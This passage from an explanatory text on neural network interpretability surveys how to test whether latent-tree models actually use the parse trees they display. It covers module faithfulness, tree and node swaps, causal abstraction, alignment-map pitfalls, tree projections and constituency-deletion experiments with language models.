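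The remedies raised the score from 0.11 to 0.47 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The new score is still only about half of the maximum. The find module improved from 0.12 to 0.52, while the module that moves from one object to a related one fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Subramanian and colleagues point out that this last module often deals with very small objects, which are hard to mark.

In the same test on questions about written passages, a lower score means that modules select the right words more reliably. Training some modules directly on their own steps improved the score from 11.2 to 6.5 without reducing performance. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing worsened it to 8.4. Without a separate step for finding the largest number, the find module has to pick out the longest touchdown instead of all touchdowns.

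More faithful modules did not always generalise better. On the images, the version with the least faithful modules tended to do best on new kinds of program. On the passages, the networks learned from questions about maximums and "greater than" and were tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Training the modules directly raised the test score from 32.3 to 78.3.

Comparing modules with human labels tests faithfulness here, rather than just plausibility, because each module's name implies what it should select and the labels can show whether it does. A parse tree has no such names. It groups two phrases together without specifying what the cell should produce from them, so a reader has to supply a hypothesis before running a similar test.

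### A good parse from one number per word

A correct tree can also mislead readers about how the parser found it. *Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition* (2019) introduced a network that learns to parse image captions without training on correct trees. It merges greedily, like Gumbel Tree-LSTM, and during training it receives a reward when the resulting phrases match the image. The idea came from a theory that children learn syntax by first understanding what words and phrases mean.

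In *What is Learned in Visually Grounded Neural Syntax Acquisition* (2020), Kojima, Averbuch-Elor and colleagues tested how much of this network was needed to produce its trees. The original represented each word with 512 numbers when choosing merges. They reduced this to one or two numbers and simplified the scoring, so the network could represent few distinctions between grammatical roles. In the best training setup, their reproduction of the original had an F1 of 54.9 against trees from a conventional parser. The versions with one and two numbers scored 55.5 and 55.2.

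Another version with a single number per word reached 57.5 using a scoring rule with no learned numbers of its own. For neighbours with values x and y, the score is

(x + 20y) / 21

and the merged phrase takes the larger of the two values. An example with invented values shows how far this rule can go. In "girl holding a picture", let the four words have the values 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.6. The right-hand value counts 20 times as much as the left-hand one, so "a picture" has the highest score, 0.57, and the parser merges it first. The new phrase has the value 0.6, so "holding" joins it next, and "girl" comes last:

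(girl (holding (a picture)))

This is the conventional tree, but to produce it the parser needed only a high value for "picture" and a preference for merging towards the right. The tree therefore doesn't show that the parser recognises a verb and its object.

Kojima and colleagues found that the learned values mostly measure how concrete a noun is. Words such as "giraffe" and "elephant" had the highest values, while "traveller" and "spot" had low ones. The values correlated at 0.94 with concreteness estimates taken from the original network, so the larger network had learned much the same thing.

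They then replaced every noun in the test captions with the most concrete word, so that the parser received "elephant holding an elephant". In the best training setup, this raised the original network's F1 from 54.6 to 60.2. The changed sentences were nonsense, but their nouns were easier for the network to recognise. In the most basic setup, where the replacement word was "herd", the original network's F1 fell from 51.0 to 47.6. When the researchers excluded one unusual run from the selection of the word, the replacement became "cat" and F1 rose to 57.2 instead.

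The similar F1 scores are weak evidence alone, because two parsers can score equally well with different trees. Kojima and colleagues therefore compared the trees directly. In the best setup, trees from the one-number version and the original had an average F1 of 85.6 with each other, compared with 92.8 between two sets of runs of the original. The simple version reproduces most of the original's behaviour, and the remaining difference could reflect something more syntactic. The noun replacement is stronger evidence about the original because it changes the input to that network.

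## How to test whether a network uses the tree it shows

To find out whether a network relies on its tree, researchers have to change something inside the trained network and observe the effect on its output. They can force it to merge along another tree or replace the vector at one node. These interventions are most informative when researchers can predict the new output, because damaging almost any network changes its output.

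### Swapping the tree

Havrylov and colleagues write the output of a recursive network as f(x, t), where x is the input and t is the tree. Their cell learns as if the tree came from outside, so after training a researcher can bypass the parser and supply a different tree, t′. The learned numbers stay fixed, and the quantity to measure is

change rate = share of inputs x for which f(x, t′) and f(x, t) give different answers

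Comparing accuracy is not enough to show whether a network uses the tree. A network that is 70 per cent accurate with either tree could still change its answer on up to 60 per cent of inputs, if it made mistakes on different inputs with each tree.

The smallest possible swap is a rotation, which turns ((a b) c) into (a (b c)) or the reverse, replacing one constituent with another. The expression [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7] 0] has eight symbols, so its tree has six constituents besides the whole expression, and a different rotation removes each one. One of these rotations breaks up the inner list by merging "[MIN 4 7" with "[MAX 2" before the closing bracket is added. Rotations can therefore show which constituents matter. Balanced and random trees change nearly all the constituents at once, so they provide a harsher but less specific test.

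If the answers rarely change even when the trees are random, the displayed tree can't explain them, however sensible it looks. The cell may have learned to disregard the tree, a leaf encoder may be supplying the information without it, or the cell may be associative, so that every tree gives the same result. With only three labels, as in natural language inference, some answers will also stay the same by chance, so it helps to record how much the probabilities change too.

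Changed answers are harder to interpret. A cell that has learned from good trees may never have merged "7" with "]", and its output for such a pair could be meaningless. Arithmetic allows a sharper test, because each grouping has a definite value:

| Tree forced on 2 + 4 × 4 + 3 | Answer if the cell calculates along the tree |
|---|---|
| (2 + (4 × 4)) + 3, the network's own tree | 21 |
| 2 + ((4 × 4) + 3) | 21 |
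| ((2 + 4) × 4) + 3 | 27 |
| 2 + (4 × (4 + 3)) | 30 |
| (2 + 4) × (4 + 3) | 42 |

A network whose answers match the right-hand column calculates along whatever tree it receives. One that answers 21 every time overrides the tree and follows the order of operations. The second row is a control, since the tree is new but the correct answer is the same. If the network gets that row wrong too, its other changed answers probably come from trouble handling new trees. The test is fair only if training included expressions with brackets, such as (2 + 4) × 4, since otherwise the cell has never multiplied a sum. This could matter a good deal, because the tiny cell that Hupkes and colleagues analysed represented sums and differences with different vectors even when their values were equal.

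ListOps has no rival readings of this kind, because the brackets are part of the input. Given a tree that cuts through the lists, a ListOps cell can only override the tree or fail. Drawing the replacement trees from the parser's own probabilities avoids unfamiliar merges, because the cell was trained on such trees. This works for Gumbel Tree-LSTM, which spreads its probability over many shallow trees, but not for a parser that has converged on one tree per input. The replacement trees can also come from a second training run. Two runs of Gumbel Tree-LSTM share only about half of their constituents, so giving one run's trees to the other run's cell would show whether the cell depends on the particular groupings its own parser produced.

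The training method of Havrylov and colleagues already makes a similar comparison, between the network's results with a sampled tree and with the tree it would use at test time. Averaging the difference over many examples at the end of training would show how much the choice among the remaining candidate trees matters, but it would show little about trees the parser had already ruled out.

Training a network with random or balanced trees from the start can't replace this test, because the network's cells adapt to those trees. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea's beam search networks average over several trees, so the test has to replace more than the tree with the largest weight. In the elephant sentence, replacing only that tree would leave 60 per cent of the weight on the other original trees.

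### Swapping a node

A tree swap can show that a grouping matters without showing what the network stores for it. A node swap keeps the tree and changes one vector. The researcher runs the network on [MAX 2 [MIN 4 7] 0], replaces the vector for the inner list with one the network computed for a different list, and lets it finish:

| List that supplies the new vector | Value of that list | Predicted answer |
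|---|---|---|
| [MAX 1 4] | 4 | 4 |
| [MAX 9 3] | 9 | 9 |
| [MIN 1 8] | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the predicted answer differs from both the original answer and the value of the new list, so the network cannot reach it by copying either one and has to continue the outer calculation.

In a Tree-LSTM, each node has a memory and an output, and the swap has to replace both. The researcher also has to hold the tree fixed, because the parser in Gumbel Tree-LSTM scores the cell's outputs, and the new vector could change which merges it selects. Some designs have no obvious vector to replace. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea say one advantage of their beam search network is that it provides a vector for every node of its trees, unlike Ordered Memory and their own earlier network with soft merges.

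The usefulness of a node swap depends on whether information can bypass the node. With a leaf encoder, the vectors for the last "0" and the last bracket may already contain information about the 4 and the 7. If the network still answers 4 after receiving the vector for [MAX 9 3], the information it used must have bypassed the node, and the tree is a poor guide to how the network reached its answer.

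Without such routes, swapping a node's whole vector can't establish that the cell worked out the value of the list at that node. If every word vector is independent of its context, the vector for [MAX 9 3] is the same in any expression. Putting it in place of [MIN 4 7] is then the same as running the network on [MAX 2 [MAX 9 3] 0] along the corresponding tree. Any network that gets that expression right will pass the test, even if the cell stored the operator and the digits without evaluating them.

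Swapping only part of a vector is more revealing. If a small part holds the list's value, then copying just that part from the vector for [MAX 9 3] into the vector for [MIN 4 7] should change the answer to 9. A cell that had only stored the list for later would probably not have such a part.

Partial swaps can also test for override. Suppose a network follows a left-branching tree and has just merged "[MAX 2 [MIN 4". If it handles the brackets correctly, its vector should hold two unfinished lists, one with a maximum of 2 so far and the other with a minimum of 4. Replacing only the part for the outer list with its counterpart from "[MAX 5 [MIN 6" should give a final answer of 5, and replacing only the part for the inner list should give 6. These parts are hard to find, but if both predictions held across many expressions, they would be good evidence that the cell keeps separate two lists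 that its tree has combined.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned node swaps into a general method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher writes down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, matches each of the algorithm's intermediate results with a place in the network, then makes the same swap in both and compares the outputs.

Their introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm first computes S = x + y and then adds z, and the proposed place for S is a location L in the network. For the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm gives 6. If S instead takes the value it has for (4, 5, 6), the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The network should also give 12 when its vector at L comes from its run on (4, 5, 6). For inputs a and a′, the condition is

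algorithm(a, with S taken from a′) = network(a, with L taken from a′)

If this holds for every pair of inputs, and a matching condition holds for z, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. A probe cannot establish this. Geiger and colleagues describe a network in which one unit stores exactly x + y but has no connection to the output. A probe would read the sum from that unit perfectly, but swapping the unit's value would not change the output.

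Real networks rarely satisfy the condition for every pair. *Causal Abstraction*, a later theoretical paper, *Causal Abstraction* (2023), defines a measure of partial success called interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

A high score can still be uninformative. In [MAX 9 [MIN 4 7] 0], the answer is 9 whatever the inner list evaluates to, so a network that ignored the inner list would pass every swap. Geiger and colleagues call a pair of inputs "impactful" if, under the algorithm, the swap should change the output, and these are the pairs that test the hypothesis.

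The score also depends on how well the network does the task. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) tested an account of how the language model Alpaca compares a number with two boundaries. The best score at any location was 0.86 overall, and it rose when the researchers used only inputs the model got right. On 1,000 inputs the model got wrong, the score fell but stayed far above zero, and swaps succeeded in much the same places. The model may have been using the same mechanism and narrowly missing the right answer. Reporting the two groups of inputs separately can reveal this.

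For their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues used an artificial inference task whose labels come from an algorithm that works up a tree. One example pairs "every baker eats no bread" with "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. The algorithm compares matching words, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. BERT, a pretrained Transformer, reached 88.5 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning, and a bidirectional LSTM reached 46.3 per cent.

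The researchers then tested each phrase-level step of the algorithm at many locations in both networks. For each step and location, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and tried swaps between all pairs. They linked two examples if the swaps in both directions had the predicted effect, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other, because the hypothesis holds without exception within such a group. For almost every step, BERT had a group containing a substantial share of the examples, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. For the relation between the two object phrases, the best location was in BERT's fourth layer. Probes found information about this relation at almost every location, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

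The result is good evidence that a network without a built-in tree can compute the values of a tree's nodes and use them, but weaker evidence for the tree as a whole. Geiger and colleagues tested each step separately, using a version of the algorithm with only that step between input and output, so the swaps did not establish that BERT combines the steps in the proposed order. A group also counted if it had just one impactful pair, so many of its swaps may have had no effect to predict. Unlike a latent-tree model, the networks had help with the intermediate steps, because the training data included separate labelled examples for the phrases. When the researchers removed these examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent.

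A failed swap is evidence against only the location that was tested. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network with perfect accuracy that still fails the swap test when the researcher matches the algorithm's steps to the wrong units. The paper's remedy, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the hidden state, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back, so it doesn't have to assume that a value occupies particular units. It can also find which parts of a cell's vector to exchange in a partial swap.

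### Alignments that fit anything

When we learn where to make the swap, the learned function, or alignment map, may itself perform part of the computation that the test attributes to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm fits any network that solves the task.

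The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, so each state identifies its input. The second is that every possible output has some hidden state that produces it. A flexible enough map can then in effect identify the inputs that produced the two states, compute the algorithm's output, and choose a state that makes the network give the same output. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one and that the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

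A recursive cell that fully evaluated its lists would violate the first assumption, since it would give [MIN 4 7] and [MAX 1 4] the same vector. But a trained cell probably leaves small differences between the two vectors, and a flexible map could use those differences.

One of the tasks that Sutter and colleagues used has a small tree of its own. The network receives four items and decides whether

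(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

One candidate algorithm computes both inner comparisons before combining them, and another computes only the left one as a separate step. With linear maps, both algorithms scored substantially lower in the network's third layer, which suggested that the comparisons were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent even in an untrained network with random weights.

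The second task used language models from the Pythia family. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines which of the two names is repeated. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, and also aligned it with small trained models that never learned the task. A perfect score from such a map therefore doesn't show that the network uses the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

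The most direct control these experiments suggest is an untrained copy of the network. If a map fits the copy equally well, its fit is not evidence of what training produced. A researcher can also compare simple and complex maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps became accurate at about the same time as the model itself, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Linear maps are not completely reliable either, since they were sometimes more accurate than the model.

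Another useful control is to test the map on new content. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. For ListOps, the equivalent would be to fit the map on some combinations of operators and digits and test it on others. It also makes sense to fit a rival tree, such as a balanced one, using the same kind of map and the same amount of data. If both trees fit equally well, the good fit is no reason to prefer the displayed one.

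Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem but may miss real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no large pretrained language model is known to store such an intermediate value non-linearly, but it also cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. Latent-tree models resemble those small networks more than large language models, so for them a failed linear swap is weak evidence that the value is missing.

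The theorem doesn't affect swaps of whole node vectors, because the tree specifies where they are and no map has to be learned. But these swaps can't show whether a vector holds a value or a stored list. Swapping only part of a vector can help distinguish the two, but it requires a learned map and therefore the controls.

### Inferring a tree from the network

All these tests start from a tree or an algorithm that someone has proposed. Another approach is to infer a tree from the network's behavior and compare it with the displayed one. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, infer trees for Transformers, which have no tree to display. In a network that builds its vectors strictly along a tree, the vector for a constituent doesn't depend on the words outside it. They therefore look for the tree whose constituents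 have vectors that depend least on the words around them.

For a stretch of words p in a sentence S, they compute one vector with the whole sentence visible and another while hiding the words outside p. The distance between the two is the span contextual invariance, which, despite its name, is low when the surroundings matter little:

SCI(S, p) = d(vector of p within S, vector of p alone)

Here d is 1 minus the cosine similarity. A tree's score is the sum of d over its constituents, and the tree with the lowest score is the tree projection. In an invented example, the distances for "red apples are delicious" are 0.05 for "red apples", 0.40 for "apples are", 0.10 for "are delicious", 0.30 for "red apples are" and 0.35 for "apples are delicious". Single words and the whole sentence add the same amount to every tree, so the example leaves them out.

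| Tree | Sum of distances |
|---|---|
| ((red apples) (are delicious)) | 0.15 |
| (((red apples) are) delicious) | 0.35 |
| (red (apples (are delicious))) | 0.45 |
| ((red (apples are)) delicious) | 0.70 |
| (red ((apples are) delicious)) | 0.75 |

The first tree has the lowest sum, 0.15. Murty and colleagues measure how tree-like the network is by subtracting that sum from the average over all trees, which gives 0.48 − 0.15 = 0.33. If they used only the lowest sum, a network that ignored context altogether would look perfectly tree-like, even though every tree would fit it equally well.

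They also proved that the total of the lowest sums over all sentences is an upper limit on the error of the best tree-structured imitation of the network. The limit is exact, and the method finds the best possible trees, if the vector of each phrase alone is also the best single substitute for its vectors in the sentences where it occurs. In practice, they search for the trees greedily from the top down.

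Murty and colleagues trained eight Transformers on three tasks. In two of the tasks, the networks turn sentences into logical formulas, and in the third they carry out nested operations on lists. Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training, and on two of the tasks the inferred trees also moved closer to the gold trees. More tree-like networks tended to do better on new combinations of familiar parts. The tree-likeness score predicted this success better than ordinary accuracy did on both datasets where the researchers compared the two.

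The trees also predicted how noise in one word affected the vectors of other words. When the researchers added noise to one word, the vector of another word a given distance away usually changed more if both words were in the same inferred constituent than if they were in different ones. This held for six of the eight networks, and random trees showed no such difference.

The level of agreement with gold trees partly reflects how Murty and colleagues chose a cut-off in their method. The method lets each word's representation draw on the surrounding words in the network's early layers, up to the cut-off, and they chose the one that gave the best match with gold trees. The trend during training is still informative. The results also depended on the training task. When the networks learned to fill in missing words instead, only two of five became more tree-like and none moved towards the gold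 trees.

Applying the method directly to a latent-tree model would be circular, because without a leaf encoder every constituent in the displayed tree has a distance of exactly 0. Even "7 ] 0" would have a distance of 0 in a ListOps network that keeps the 7 and the 0 apart. With a leaf encoder, the distances could vary, and the method would at least show how much context each node contains.

Tree reconstruction error, which Jacob Andreas introduced in 2019, has a similar problem. It takes a tree for each input, fits a function that combines the parts along that tree, and measures how far the results are from the network's own vectors. Murty and colleagues object that this requires gold trees and that the fitting takes a lot of computation. In a latent-tree model, the displayed tree could reach an error of zero, because the network's own cell is a function that fits perfectly. It would be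 more interesting to test whether some other tree fits new inputs just as well.

Contextual decomposition, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced for LSTMs in 2018, splits each hidden state into a part from a chosen phrase and a part from everything else, then follows both through the gates to the network's final score. Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended the method later that year and built a tree by repeatedly joining the pieces of the input that interact most strongly. This tree could differ from the displayed one and so reveal something new. But the gates are non-linear and don't separate cleanly into two parts, so the split depends partly on a convention.

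If a network answers ListOps perfectly, its answers depend only on the expression, so a tree inferred from those answers alone will match the task however the network computes them. To learn how the network works, one has to use its errors, probabilities or internal vectors.

### Trees inferred from the behaviour of language models

Large language models have no tree to swap, and outside researchers often see only their text. *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2024) describes a task that reveals how a model groups words from the answers it gives. In the prompt, John has a special way of speaking and would say "she had" for "She had an idea". The model must then guess what he would say for "We put some orders together". Answering "We put together" removes the constituent "some orders", while "We put some" removes "orders together", which is not a constituent.

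The researchers gave the task to native speakers of English and Chinese and to ChatGPT, with 24 items per person or run. Both people and ChatGPT deleted constituents more often than chance. In English, they mostly deleted a phrase in the same tree position as the one in the example, while in Chinese they leaned towards a phrase of the same grammatical type. This difference remained when the researchers wrote English and Chinese sentences with identical structure and word order.

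On those matched sentences, people deleted a constituent 93 per cent of the time in English and 97 per cent in Chinese. ChatGPT did so 87 per cent of the time in English but only 43 per cent in Chinese, which is above chance but far from consistent. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 produced results broadly like ChatGPT's.

Liu and colleagues showed the same sentence with many different examples to collect enough deletions to reconstruct a whole tree for it, both for people and for the model. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in September 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*, the study had 372 participants, and the sentence representations are tree-structured and actively used.

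This is stronger evidence that the model uses the tree than a probe would give, because the groupings affect what the model writes and the prompt never mentions grammar. An LSTM trained only on this task was close to chance after one example and needed about 50 to match people and ChatGPT on the first version. However, that LSTM had no earlier training on language, so the comparison doesn't separate knowledge of trees from other knowledge of English. Deleting a constituent also tends to leave a more natural sentence. For example, "We put together" is more natural than "We put some". A model that chose the deletion that left the most fluent sentence might therefore make many of the same deletions. Testing this would require sentences in which deleting a non-constituent leaves the more natural result.
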